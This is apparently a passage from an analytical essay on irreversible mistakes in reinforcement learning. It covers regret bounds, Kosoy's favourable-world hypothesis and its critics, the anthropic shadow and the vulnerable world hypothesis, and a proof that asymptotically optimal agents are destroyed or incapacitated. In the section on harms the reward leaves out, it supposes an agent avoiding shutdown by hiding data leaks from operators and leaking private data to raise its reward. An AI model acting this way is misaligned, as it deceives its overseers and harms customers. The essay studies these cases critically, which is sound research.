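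Restoring an earlier state exactly can still do harm by erasing work that other people have done since. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi changed a text file and then added a later edit, as a colleague might. Writing back the saved copy restored the original file exactly but erased the later edit. A procedure that compares the original with both sets of changes preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, if an agent creates a database table and someone else adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but also deletes that person's row.

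In a communicating MDP, there is always a path back to the earlier state. In these experiments that path existed, but taking it caused a new loss. If the state includes the colleague's later work, as it should, then the goal is a state that has never occurred, in which that work is intact and the agent's mistake is removed. A path to an earlier state doesn't show that anyone can reach this new one.

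Full restoration often isn't necessary. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish restoration from *compensation*, which leaves a limited difference that the responsible party accepts. In their tests with the database program SQLite, deleting a newly created table sometimes left behind an empty internal table that wasn't there before, which most operators wouldn't mind. A refund is a less clear case. Waghmare and Sufi note that having a refund or delete function doesn't show that an action's consequences are limited, and that people may suffer serious harm before any compensation arrives.

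In regret theory, a mistake is recoverable if the agent can get back to the best long-run rate of reward. The agent doesn't have to restore what was lost or compensate anyone for it. Suppose a customer leaves in anger after an outage and a new customer takes their place. The reward rate is back to normal, so the agent has recovered for the purposes of a regret bound, even though the first customer has received nothing. Much of the disagreement over whether real mistakes are recoverable comes from confusing restoration, compensation and a return to the best reward rate. Four kinds of mistake show how much these standards can differ.

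### Destroyed equipment

Moldovan and Abbeel think that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. They give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which can't recover "on its own" after crashing. But most machines have owners, and if the environment includes a workshop with spare rotors, the owner can repair the helicopter and the run can continue after a delay. The crash then permanently loses only the flying time and the price of the parts.

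A helicopter crash matters less when the helicopter belongs to a fleet. Suppose each of 100 helicopters crashes on average once per 100 days of flying and takes five days to replace. About 5% of the fleet is then out of service at any time. An agent that learned from all the crashes could reduce that share, and a regret bound might describe its progress quite well, provided the reward also counted the cost of the parts.

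This works only as long as replacements keep arriving. The fleet would use up a fixed stock of 20 spare helicopters in about three weeks, and every crash after that would be permanent. The stock of spares is part of the state, and if it can only fall, the environment isn't communicating, however quickly the mechanics work. A large fleet also doesn't protect against a shared fault. If all 100 helicopters run the same control software, one bad update can bring them all down at once.

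Some machines operate where nobody can repair them. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's test problems is exploring Martian terrain, where nobody can tow a stuck rover. Kosoy mentions spaceships as equipment too expensive to learn on by trial and error. The claim that such machines break before the agent has explored them is convincing. It is harder to assess for *most* physical systems, since Moldovan and Abbeel support it with examples and don't survey how often owners can repair or replace what an agent breaks.

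Under their definition, a policy is safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the machine, a return policy would bring it back to its home state with a probability of at least δ. A novice pilot meets this condition with a model helicopter by flying so low that it would land safely if switched off.

The agent must also be able to identify the return policy. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two environments are equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Both have a way back from a certain state, but the routes differ. Moldovan and Abbeel count entering that state as unsafe. The communicating condition would not exclude this case, because each environment, taken separately, has some policy that leads back.

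### Deaths

Death is the clearest example of an irreversible harm. Courts and insurers can compensate the relatives, but not the person who died, who loses all the years they would otherwise have lived. Yet a model can easily represent death as recoverable.

A surgical robot might receive a reward of 1 for each patient who survives and 0 for each who dies. The next patient arrives whatever happened to the last one, so the robot can always return to the best rate of reward. Its regret is the expected number of extra deaths compared with the best policy. If regret equals the square root of the number of operations, 1,000 extra patients are expected to die in the first million operations. This regret is sublinear, but the number of extra deaths still grows without limit.

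The guarantee would still have some value, because it limits the number of avoidable deaths, and a hospital could compare that limit with the number of deaths that human surgeons cause while they learn. If the robot eventually became better than any human surgeon, some people would judge the early deaths acceptable. Whether to trade some patients' lives for the benefit of later ones is a moral judgement that the theorem does not address.

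Kosoy argues that most learning methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The surgical model relies on the second assumption because it treats each patient as a new episode. Kosoy considers both assumptions unacceptable for surgery and rescue work, unless the agent can reliably train in a simulation. Fatal mistakes in a simulation harm no one, but the simulation helps only to the extent that it reproduces the details that kill real patients.

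The model also assumes that deaths don't affect the supply of patients. After enough deaths, the hospital would presumably withdraw the robot, and the robot would stop receiving reward. A death could therefore be a trap for the agent as well, but because of the hospital's response rather than the patient's loss.

### Leaked information

If the maintenance agent sends the customer database to the wrong address, it can ask the recipient to delete the message, but nothing can make the recipient forget what they have already read. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even when the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. A backup doesn't help either, since it restores lost data and not lost confidentiality.

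An agent can sometimes recover from leaking information, even though nobody can be made to forget it, because someone else can make the information useless. If the agent leaks a password, the system's owner can change it, usually within minutes. The owner thereby makes the leak effectively reversible, and the loss is limited to what an outsider did with the password before the change. If the outsider used it to download medical records, the owner can't fix that leak the same way, because patients can't change their diagnoses.

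Recovery from a leak therefore depends on whether the leaked fact can change. People can change passwords, access keys and card numbers, but not illnesses, past conversations or trade secrets, although some of these become less important with age. Leaking a company's quarterly results does irreversible damage, but only during the few weeks before the company publishes them.

It can be unclear whether a disclosure has taken place. Many tool calls send notifications as a side effect, for instance when an agent edits a shared document and everyone who follows it gets an email. Waghmare and Sufi rate such a call by whether the edit is recoverable and ignore the notification. A reviewer who took every possible observer into account would give a more severe rating. One of the paper's authors reviewed 148 tools, approving ratings that an AI had mostly proposed. Of these tools, 67 received a more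 severe class than in the original registry and six a milder one, partly because of assumptions about outside observers. This was not an independent check, but it suggests that even people working from the same written definitions can disagree about whether an action can be undone.

### Changed beliefs

An agent that talks to people can change what they believe, including by mistake, as when it gives a customer wrong advice about a pension. The belief can often be changed back, because the agent can correct itself, or a friend or a newspaper can argue the other side. But even if the customer returns to their original opinion, they still remember both conversations, and anything they did in between still has consequences. A person may be able to move their savings back at a cost, but they can't change a vote they have already cast.

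The seriousness of a changed belief depends on how long it lasts without correction. Suppose a conversation shifts a person's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the effect halves every month, little more than 1 point remains after three months, and the shift has mostly reversed without anyone's help. If the effect doesn't fade, the shift is permanent unless someone intervenes. A survey immediately after the conversation would measure 10 points in both cases, so only experiments that survey the same people again later can tell a temporary change from a lasting one. A lasting change is not necessarily harmful, since people who learn something true usually benefit from remembering it.

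Memory creates a more general difficulty for the theory. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an overview of a mathematical research programme on AI alignment, describes traps as especially troublesome when an agent deals with other agents, because the others remember. The environment is then "irreversible by design" unless something can erase their memory, in which case the standard theory fails in other ways.

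A customer who has caught a maintenance agent in a false statement will read its next message with suspicion, and no policy can return the customer to the state of never having been misled. A long period of good behaviour may rebuild trust, which would make the mistake effectively reversible. But the agent can't repeat its first conversation with that customer to see whether a different answer would have worked better. It can try the other answer on a new customer, so a large population provides something like resets. This works less well when customers talk to one another or read about the agent in the news.

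### Harms that the reward leaves out

In all four cases the verdict depended on whose loss the model included. Regret and Kosoy's notion of a trap are both defined only in terms of reward. A harm that doesn't affect the reward, now or later, therefore adds nothing to regret and can't be a trap, however severe it is.

The maintenance agent's reward is the share of requests that the servers answer. If the agent copies the customer database to a public site because the site responds faster, that share may go up. The agent's regret then falls, even though the customers have suffered an irreversible loss. Comparing the agent with the reference policy doesn't protect them, because the reference policy is the one that earns the most reward, and it might publish the database too. A regret guarantee would then mean that the agent will eventually earn almost as much reward as a policy that publishes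 private data.

Whether including the harm in the reward fixes this depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the operator subtracts 1,000 once for each leak. In Kosoy's scaling, this lowers the agent's utility by (1 − γ)·1,000, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A single leak is therefore never a trap in the limit, however large the penalty, because any one-time loss becomes negligible relative to an endless future.

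The operator could instead lower the reward at every later step, for example by rewarding the agent for the share of a million customers whose data are still private. One customer's leaked record then permanently reduces the value by a millionth. This is a trap under the limiting definition, but it is far too small to count as one when judged by the share of value destroyed. To the customer, it may be a very large loss. Whichever formula is used, the operator still has to decide how much one person's loss weighs against everyone else's gain.

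Shutting down an agent can count as an irreversible mistake even when it protects people. Suppose the operators discover that the agent has leaked customers' private data, and they shut it down for good. If its reward is 0 from then on, the shutdown destroys all the value it could still have obtained, so any action that leads to shutdown is a trap. But the shutdown also protects the customers from further leaks. An agent that learns to avoid this trap might do so by keeping the data private or by hiding leaks from the operators, and its regret would be equally low either way.

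If the operators always repaired and restarted the agent, a shutdown would only delay it. They could also promise never to switch it off. Either arrangement could help make the environment communicating, and so help a regret guarantee apply, but the promise would do so by taking away the customers' best way to stop the harm.

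## The argument that the world forgives most mistakes

Humans are born knowing almost nothing about the world and learn about it partly by making mistakes. Humanity has lived this way for at least 200,000 years without dying out. In 2018 Kosoy, who later proposed the definition of a trap given above, argued that this success needs an explanation. If the explanation is some feature of our world, theorists could assume that feature and try to prove guarantees that hold despite traps.

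### From human learning to a favourable world

The argument has four steps:

1. No agent can learn to do well in every possible environment, because in the Heaven-or-Hell problem any first choice is disastrous in one of the two possible worlds.
2. Humans nevertheless do well in a world that they did not know beforehand.
3. Something about our world must therefore make its traps avoidable for learners like us.
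4. One candidate is that a single person or a small group can seldom lead all of humanity into a trap, and that large numbers of people seldom try the same unusual thing at once.

The third step needs some defence, because a teacher could also have kept the learner safe. Small children explore constantly, and their parents stop them from drinking bleach. The parents learned about poisons from other people, and everyone evolved a dislike of bitter tastes. But Kosoy points out that humanity as a whole had no teacher, so the chain of parents and ancestors has to end with a learner that avoided traps without being warned.

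The fourth step explains how that could happen. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain mushroom is poisonous, and one person eats it and dies. The mushroom was a trap for that person, but the rest of humanity can learn from the death that it is poisonous. Kosoy very roughly likens human history to learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. The learner here is humanity, so a guarantee of this kind would protect the species, not the person who eats the mushroom.

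A critic who debated the argument with Kosoy objected that people avoid the greatest dangers by thinking rather than by trial and error. For example, people did not learn to avoid nuclear war by fighting nuclear wars. The critic's other example was CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that no one is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. The critic therefore thought a single human life was the wrong unit for explaining how humanity avoids disasters on this scale.

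Kosoy replied that "learning" here means only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. An agent that deduces a danger from theory is still learning in this sense, and each generation's use of its predecessors' knowledge is learning across episodes. This answers the objection to the word, but if reasoning is what mostly protects us, then the important feature of our world is that people can predict its dangers, rather than that small groups can't do much harm.

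On ozone, Kosoy added that CFCs never gave a small group the means to destroy humanity, and that governments, as far as Kosoy knew, acted only once some damage was apparent. In fact, both foresight and visible damage played a part. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 based on chemical theory, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A global treaty followed in 1987.

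The ozone case also counts against the other half of the fourth step. Millions of people bought refrigerators and spray cans, and so tried the same new chemicals at once without agreeing to. Markets regularly coordinate people in this way. A world in which no small group can cause a catastrophe may still contain traps that a large population can enter through separate purchases.

### Evolution and early experiments

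Kosoy's broadest evidence is the history of life. Evolution also resembles a learning algorithm, because it tests random changes to genes. In billions of years it has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth. Kosoy found this hard to explain unless destruction on that scale is difficult.

The critic answered that most species have died out. The death of 99% of humans would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild, and so would our extinction even if another intelligent species could evolve afterward. The evolutionary record therefore supports a guarantee for life in general, which is far weaker than the guarantee people want for themselves. Even life in general has had large shocks. More than two billion years ago, oxygen-producing bacteria changed the whole atmosphere and may have killed much of the life that could not tolerate oxygen.

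Another kind of evidence comes from the history of science. The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world. They had few other ways to make progress, and their experiments turned out to be safe. Kosoy knew of only two physics projects that had raised serious worries of this kind. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction throughout the atmosphere. Decades later, people worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. In both cases, physicists already knew enough to name a specific danger.

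The early experimenters had some reason for confidence, because lightning had been producing much larger sparks than theirs for billions of years. Physicists similarly argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays had long been striking the Moon at comparable energies without destroying it. This reasoning is better than plain optimism, but it covers only actions that resemble something nature has already done many times, so it offers little reassurance about an AI agent with access to a company's accounts.

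Kosoy also argues for some optimism because an agent without it may never correct a mistaken belief about danger. Suppose an agent believes there is a 1% chance that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell and cost it all future value, set here at 1. Otherwise, lifting the arm gains it 0.001. The expected loss of 0.01 outweighs the expected gain, so the agent keeps its arm down. It then never observes anything that would correct its belief, so it never lifts the arm. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia" and suspects that some optimism is part of what we mean by rationality.

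The critic saw no need for optimism as a principle, because evolution selects among many sets of starting beliefs, or *priors*. Animals with paralysing priors leave no descendants, and the survivors have priors that happen to suit our world. But the critic granted that this doesn't explain why any simple prior should work well in our universe at all. By this point the two largely agreed that the world must have some helpful structure, though they still disagreed about whether that structure makes trial and error safe.

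### Learning one layer at a time

Kosoy's more exact version of the hypothesis involves a sequence of learners A0, A1, A2 and so on, each more powerful than the one before. Evolution might come first, followed by humanity as a whole, then individuals and small groups, and perhaps eventually advanced AI. Each learner inherits the knowledge of its predecessors. The environment is favourable if it meets the following conditions:

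- A0 falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per unit of time, where ε₀ is small.
- If A0 runs for a time T₀, short enough that ε₀·T₀ is far below 1, and A1 then takes over with everything A0 has observed, A1 falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁.
- The same holds for A2 after A1 has run for a time T₁, and for every later learner.

The product ε₀·T₀ is roughly the chance that A0 falls into a trap during its turn. Even if this chance is small for each learner, the risk adds up over a long sequence. If 100 learners each have a 1% chance of falling into a trap, the chance that at least one does is 63%. For the whole sequence to be safe, the risks must shrink quickly from one learner to the next. If the first learner's risk is 1% and each later risk is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 2%.

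The critic doubted that humanity could safely explore its present layer, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories about deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy replied that the idea was the opposite, because people have already learned enough from earlier layers to know that nuclear war is bad, so a sensible learner has no reason to try it. The layered condition is meant to describe worlds where learners consistently gain such knowledge before they reach the trap.

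Knowledge from earlier layers can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. The error exposed people on nearby islands to fallout, but the world survived it. The world is layered only if such errors remain survivable as the learners become more powerful.

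### Acting on a 5% belief

A further objection is that the learning algorithm could itself choose a catastrophic action. Kosoy had mentioned Thompson sampling as an example of learning that is not pure trial and error. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It never tries an action that it is certain is bad. But suppose it gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, perhaps because war would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Each new draw then has a 5% chance of leading the agent to start a war, so after 14 draws war is more likely than not.

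This is a serious problem for Thompson sampling, but an agent can avoid it by weighing all its hypotheses together. If such an agent put 95% of its belief on the hypothesis that war is terrible, it would keep the peace. The critic preferred these agents and was willing to give up asymptotic optimality for them. Kosoy's main reservation was that finding the best plan under mixed beliefs is computationally intractable in general, even for a limited number of fairly simple hypotheses.

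Kosoy also suggested changing the beliefs themselves. The agent would reduce the probability of any environment in which its own policy does badly:

ξ(μ) ∝ ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · Regret(μ)).

Here ξ₀(μ) is the original probability of environment μ, ξ(μ) is the new one, and Regret(μ) is the value the agent's policy loses in μ compared with the best policy for μ. The number β sets how optimistic the agent is. The policy is in turn a slightly randomised version of the best policy for the new beliefs, so the agent has to find beliefs and a policy that are consistent with each other.

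In the nuclear example, suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice 0 in each environment, β is 5, and we ignore the small randomisation. An agent that keeps the peace has a regret of 0 if war is bad and 1 if war is good. The formula multiplies the probability of the hypothesis that war is good by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, which reduces it from 5% to about 1 in 2,800. Thompson sampling would then start a war far less often.

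But the formula has another solution. An agent that starts the war has a regret of 1 if war is bad, so the probability of that hypothesis falls from 95% to about 11%. War is then the right choice under the agent's new beliefs. Kosoy expected the agent to settle on peace, because it would begin with a policy suited to the more likely hypothesis. That is plausible, but it means that the agent's safety still depends on its original beliefs.

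The critic called the formula a hack because it makes the agent assume that the world is kind to it in general, when the agent should rely on the specific ways the world is known to be kind. The critic compared this to assuming that objects mysteriously end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

Kosoy had doubts about the layered condition too. Whether early observations reveal a later trap depends on what else the agent thinks might be true, so the condition concerns the whole range of worlds that the agent considers possible. Assuming that early observations always reveal later traps may therefore amount to assuming that the agent's prior is learnable, meaning that some algorithm can do almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start. The hypothesis was supposed to explain why the prior is learnable.

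A related difficulty is that any learnable set of environments has a policy that avoids its traps, namely the successful learning algorithm itself. The assumption has more content if A0 must be simple. For example, the claim that random mutation, or people tinkering without much theory, rarely destroys everything could be false. Kosoy suggested limiting how much computation A0 may use.

### Physical reasons why mistakes stay small

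The critic then suggested that a better theory could start from several features of our universe. Physical laws are the same at every place and time, so what we learn from an experiment in one laboratory applies in others. These laws also act locally, and most effects of an action fade after a while, for example by dissipating as heat. When the maintenance agent restarts a server, it hardly affects the neighbouring building.

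The butterfly effect is compatible with this. A tiny disturbance can change the weather weeks later, but nobody can predict in which direction, so a planner can treat such effects as noise. Other effects fade only partly. The critic's example was an earthquake, which causes countless separate events, but its important long-term effects can be summarized by quantities such as lost production and damage to people's health.

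Computers are an exception, because a small change in a program can have large and predictable effects. The critic noted that someone usually designs and maintains such a system, so at least some agents can understand how it works. The maintenance agent can often consult the people who wrote the software or read their documentation.

Small things also often behave like big ones. A city resembles a nation in many ways, so a government can try out a policy in one city first, just as an engineer tries an update on a test server. Many copies of an agent can try different strategies, and the copies that succeed can take over the resources of those that fail. Finally, agents with shared interests help one another, as when parents make a home safe for their children.

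Kosoy found these principles reasonable and condensed some of them into one: the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as no one applies too much "optimization power". This is because effects are local and fade, and because many agents act separately. Some changes can even be permanent, such as a farmer poisoning a field, if they stay local and there is enough room elsewhere.

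These reasons fail for some environmental problems. Globaia's *anthropocene traps*, an overview of self-reinforcing problems that human societies have created, mentions tipping points, where a change begins to amplify itself and reversing it takes a much larger change than the one that caused it. It also lists persistent technologies and materials, such as nuclear weapons, which no one can uninvent, and chemicals that stay in soil for centuries. The effects in these cases do not fade. Globaia uses "trap" more loosely than Kosoy does, and some of the damage can be repaired with great effort, but each case weakens the general claim that local mistakes stay small.

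Things that copy themselves are another exception. The ripples from a rock thrown into a pond weaken as they spread, but a virus uses the energy of each new host to make more viruses. A computer worm does the same with other people's machines. If the maintenance agent released a worm by mistake, distance would offer little protection.

Small tests can also miss a threshold that matters only at full scale. Kosoy touched on this problem in a remark about analytic functions, which are very smooth. Anyone who knows such a function exactly in a small region can work out its values everywhere else. If most real-world dangers varied smoothly, agents could extrapolate from safe experiments, though small measurement errors can grow quickly in the process. This assumption is hard to defend for software, because a program may contain an instruction such as "if the date is 1 January, delete the database".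 An agent could observe that program from February to December without learning about the deletion.

### What past survival can show

Much of the evidence for a forgiving world consists of outcomes whose opposite no one could have observed. If evolution had destroyed all life, no one would be here to observe it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the historical record the "anthropic shadow". They argued that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from past frequencies will underestimate it, because observers exist only on planets where no such catastrophe has yet happened.

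Suppose we start with equal probabilities for a safe world, where humanity had a 90% chance of surviving until now, and a dangerous one, where it had a 10% chance. By ordinary probability theory, our survival is evidence that raises the probability of the safe world from 50% to 90%. Someone persuaded by the anthropic shadow may object that our survival was certain in both worlds, given that we are here to ask, so the probability of the safe world would remain at 50%.

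The philosopher Teruji Thomas, among others, denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates in this way. An older example from John Leslie gives one reason to agree with these critics. A prisoner survives a volley from a large firing squad. He could not have observed the other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. In the same way, a safe world was more likely to produce people who could ask about their survival, so our being alive is evidence that our world is safe.

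The question becomes harder if the universe contains many inhabited planets, because some of them would have survivors under either hypothesis. Our survival is still evidence for the safe world if we compare ourselves with all observers, including those whose planets met with disaster earlier, but not if we consider only those who have survived as long as we have. The critics seem to have the better argument, because the narrower comparison leaves out the observers whose fate is at issue.

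Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it mainly reflects the kinds of action people have taken for a long time. If the risk is constant, n years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about 3/n when n is large. For 200,000 years of human history, this gives a limit of about 1 in 67,000, which is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, so the same calculation rules out only annual risks above about 3.6%. For a technology with a three-year record, the exact limit would be 63%.

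Smaller accidents are more informative, because they leave survivors and records. People can study how often agents delete a file, a database or a whole company's data, and see whether the frequency falls quickly as the damage grows. They would still have to extrapolate from these cases to larger disasters that have never happened.

### When a small group can do the damage

Kosoy's candidate explanation depends on how much harm a small group can do, and technology changes that. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone. It failed, though it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its failure fits the claim that small groups can seldom lead everyone into a trap. But such weapons are probably much easier to develop today, so the claim may not hold for a similar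 group in future.

Bostrom generalised this concern in the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true.

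In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. If a million people had the means to destroy civilisation, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year, the annual risk would be about 10%. Civilisation would then be unlikely to last more than a few decades, even if almost everyone were peaceful and well informed.

This case exposes a gap in the layered condition, which treats each layer as a single learner that avoids a trap once it knows enough. In Bostrom's example, everyone knows that the bombs are dangerous, and earlier physics may even have predicted them, but one person among a million can still act against what the others have learned. Knowledge that arrives in time protects humanity only if it reaches and restrains everyone who could do the damage.

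The two hypotheses don't directly contradict each other, because Bostrom's "devastation" need not be permanent. His definition includes losses from which civilisation might recover after some decades. For an agent with a long enough horizon, such a loss would be slow to repair but not a trap. But if a black ball led to extinction, the layered condition would fail, unless the learners of earlier layers had found a way to stop anyone from using it.

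### How capability changes the answer

Kosoy's qualification about optimisation power can be made more precise. Kosoy suggested measuring such power by how far a policy departs from some baseline, perhaps together with how much computation it uses. In a simple version, the baseline is the ordinary behaviour of people, which leads into a trap with a probability of at most ε over some period. Suppose that a new policy makes no course of action more than k times as likely as the baseline does. Its probability of entering a trap is then at most

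k · ε.

If ε is one in a million and k is 100, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. But if an AI agent considers a million plans that ordinary people would follow with equal probability, and always carries out the highest-scoring one, it makes that plan a million times as likely. Then k is a million and the bound rises to 1, a limit that any probability meets. If the agent invents a plan that people would never have followed, no finite k exists.

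When a bound excludes nothing, the past safety of ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about the agent, and an operator needs other evidence. Such a bound does not show that the agent will cause a disaster, which depends on whether the highest-scoring plans are also unusually dangerous.

Greater capability also makes mistakes easier to repair. A more capable maintenance agent can find faults sooner, restore a server faster and keep better backups. Biologists with better tools can develop vaccines more quickly. A mistake that once took a year to fix may take a day, which makes the world more forgiving.

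The two effects are asymmetrical, though, because repair needs something undamaged to work with. Imagine 100 companies that keep copies of each other's data. If an agent erases everything at one company, the other 99 can restore it, and better tools will speed up their work. If the agent can break into all 100 and erase every copy, faster repair will not help. A backup outside the agent's reach would help, but as the agent becomes more capable, it is harder to be sure that anything is out of reach.

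Widespread use of one AI system also removes some of the protection that many separate agents provide. Thousands of companies might use copies of the same model, and the copies might all fail on the same day, like the helicopters with shared control software.

Participants in this debate expect the dangers of capability to outweigh its benefits in at least some circumstances. Kosoy wrote in 2018 that the favourable-world hypothesis did not bode well for surviving AI risk, but later called this very speculative. If only agents of limited power can recover from their mistakes, a very powerful agent may make mistakes it cannot recover from, unless earlier learners have already discovered the dangers.

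The critic expected our world to fall outside the class in which learning layer by layer is safe, and objected to running algorithms that rely on that safety. But the critic also thought that an agent reasoning carefully from what it already knows would have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. On this view, capability helps when agents use it to think before acting, but does harm when they use it to explore. Bostrom's hypothesis implies that destructive power prevails by default and that the remedy is mostly institutional. None of these positions depends on repair automatically keeping pace with destruction.

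### Kosoy's later position

Kosoy restated the research programme in 2023 and still listed traps as an unsolved problem. Kosoy attributed the problem to how theorists usually define guarantees, not to a defect in the agents. None of the three lines of research proposed for dealing with traps assumes that the world is generally forgiving.

One of them keeps a much narrower form of the assumption, for agents that learn by running programs as well as by acting on the outside world. It supposes that running *most* programs does no irreversible harm. An agent that survives long enough could then learn a great deal about computation and use that knowledge to plan more safely. This is easier to believe than the original hypothesis, provided the programs run in isolation, without access to something like a live customer database.

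Another line of research looks for efficient ways to approximate the best plan under uncertainty, which is close to what the critic had recommended. The remaining one, described above in the discussion of costly mistakes, starts from a set of actions known to be safe and enlarges it as the agent learns. The agent still explores one layer at a time but needs evidence that the next layer is safe. Kosoy observes that people often learn about dangers in this way. Kosoy also points out that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is computationally intractable in general, so researchers need to find special kinds of prior for which the check is practical. Kosoy expects an agent with a rich prior to identify new safe actions only approximately.

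The 2023 restatement also contains an example of a world where the agent can recover from every mistake but which is still almost impossible to learn. An agent has to type a password of 40 binary digits. A wrong password only wastes the time spent typing it, and the agent can always try again. The environment is communicating, and its diameter is less than 80 key presses. But the agent can only find the password by guessing, which would take about 17,000 years on average at one attempt per second.

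## The argument that thorough exploration ends in destruction

A designer who doubts that the world is forgiving might want an agent that learns to act well in any world. The designer can't require sublinear regret, because the Heaven-or-Hell problem makes it impossible in some worlds. Asymptotic optimality seems weak enough to require in every world, because it only requires the agent to eventually act as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

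Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this demand is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the real world meets one further condition, then with probability 1 the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of its responses to any desired accuracy. Computable environments include worlds whose rules change over time and worlds with irreversible mistakes.

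### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let V^π(h_t) be the discounted value that the agent's policy π obtains after the history h_t, and V*(h_t), as before, the highest value that any policy could obtain. Both are scaled so that the maximum reward at every step is worth 1. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

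It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent must choose the better action with a probability that approaches 1, but a weakly optimal agent may forever choose the worse action at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because these lapses become too rare to affect the average.

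Lattimore and Hutter introduced both definitions and proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gets around this with Inq, an agent that decides partly at random when to explore. The paper notes that an agent that destroys itself on the first step still counts as asymptotically optimal, like the agent stuck in Hell.

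### The theorem

The theorem applies to any event, and destruction is only the most striking case. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a computable routine, a recognisable situation, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero such that

- the situation keeps recurring forever, and
- whenever it occurs, following the routine for k steps causes the event with a probability of at least ε.

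For the maintenance agent, the situation might be "it is midnight" and the routine might be to run an undocumented script that has a 1% chance of wiping the machines the agent runs on. As long as midnight keeps coming and the risk stays at 1%, the agent's destruction is accessible infinitely often. If no such combination of situation and routine exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

The further condition on the real world, the *No Heaven* assumption, is that the value of the agent's future never approaches 1, the highest possible value. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive nearly the maximum for almost all of the period it cares about.

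Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible.

### Why the agent must try everything

The first half of the proof shows that the agent runs every computable routine infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose in the real world the maintenance agent runs the midnight script three times and then never again.

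1. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has run the script four times, and then pays the maximum reward forever. It is computable, because it needs only the program for the real world and a counter.
2. The agent never runs the script a fourth time, so it never observes any difference between the two worlds. It therefore behaves in the same way in both.
3. At every later midnight in the second world, the best available value is 1, because one more run would lead to Heaven. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish, because it is living exactly as it would in the real world, where No Heaven holds.
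4. The gap between the two values therefore never closes in the second world. But the agent was supposed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, including this one.

So the agent has zero probability of stopping after three runs. The same argument, with a different look-alike world, applies to any other number of runs.

Discounting complicates the argument for routines of several steps. If γ is 0.9, five steps without reward followed by Heaven are worth only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so an agent that already earns 0.8 per step would be right not to take them. The proof therefore adds one step at a time. Suppose the routine is to open the administrator's console and then run the script. By the argument above, the agent opens the console at midnight infinitely often, and each time it needs only one more command to complete the routine. If it completed the routine only three times,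 it would fail in the look-alike world where the fourth completion leads to Heaven. Repeating this argument covers routines of any length.

The second half of the proof is short. If each run of the script destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving N runs is at most

(1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving is 37% after 100 runs and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent runs the script infinitely often, so its chance of surviving forever is zero unless the risk goes away.

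Exploring less and less often doesn't help. An agent that runs the script with probability 1/t at step t will have run it about 14 times, on average, after a million steps. The probability of a run at each step goes to zero, but the expected number of runs grows without limit. Even this schedule explores too little for asymptotic optimality. If some opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent takes it only once, on average, over all time.

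Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. It holds only if the dangerous situation occurs regularly, in a positive share of all steps. Midnight meets this condition, but an opportunity that arises only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on does not, so a weakly optimal agent might survive even though such rare dangers remain.

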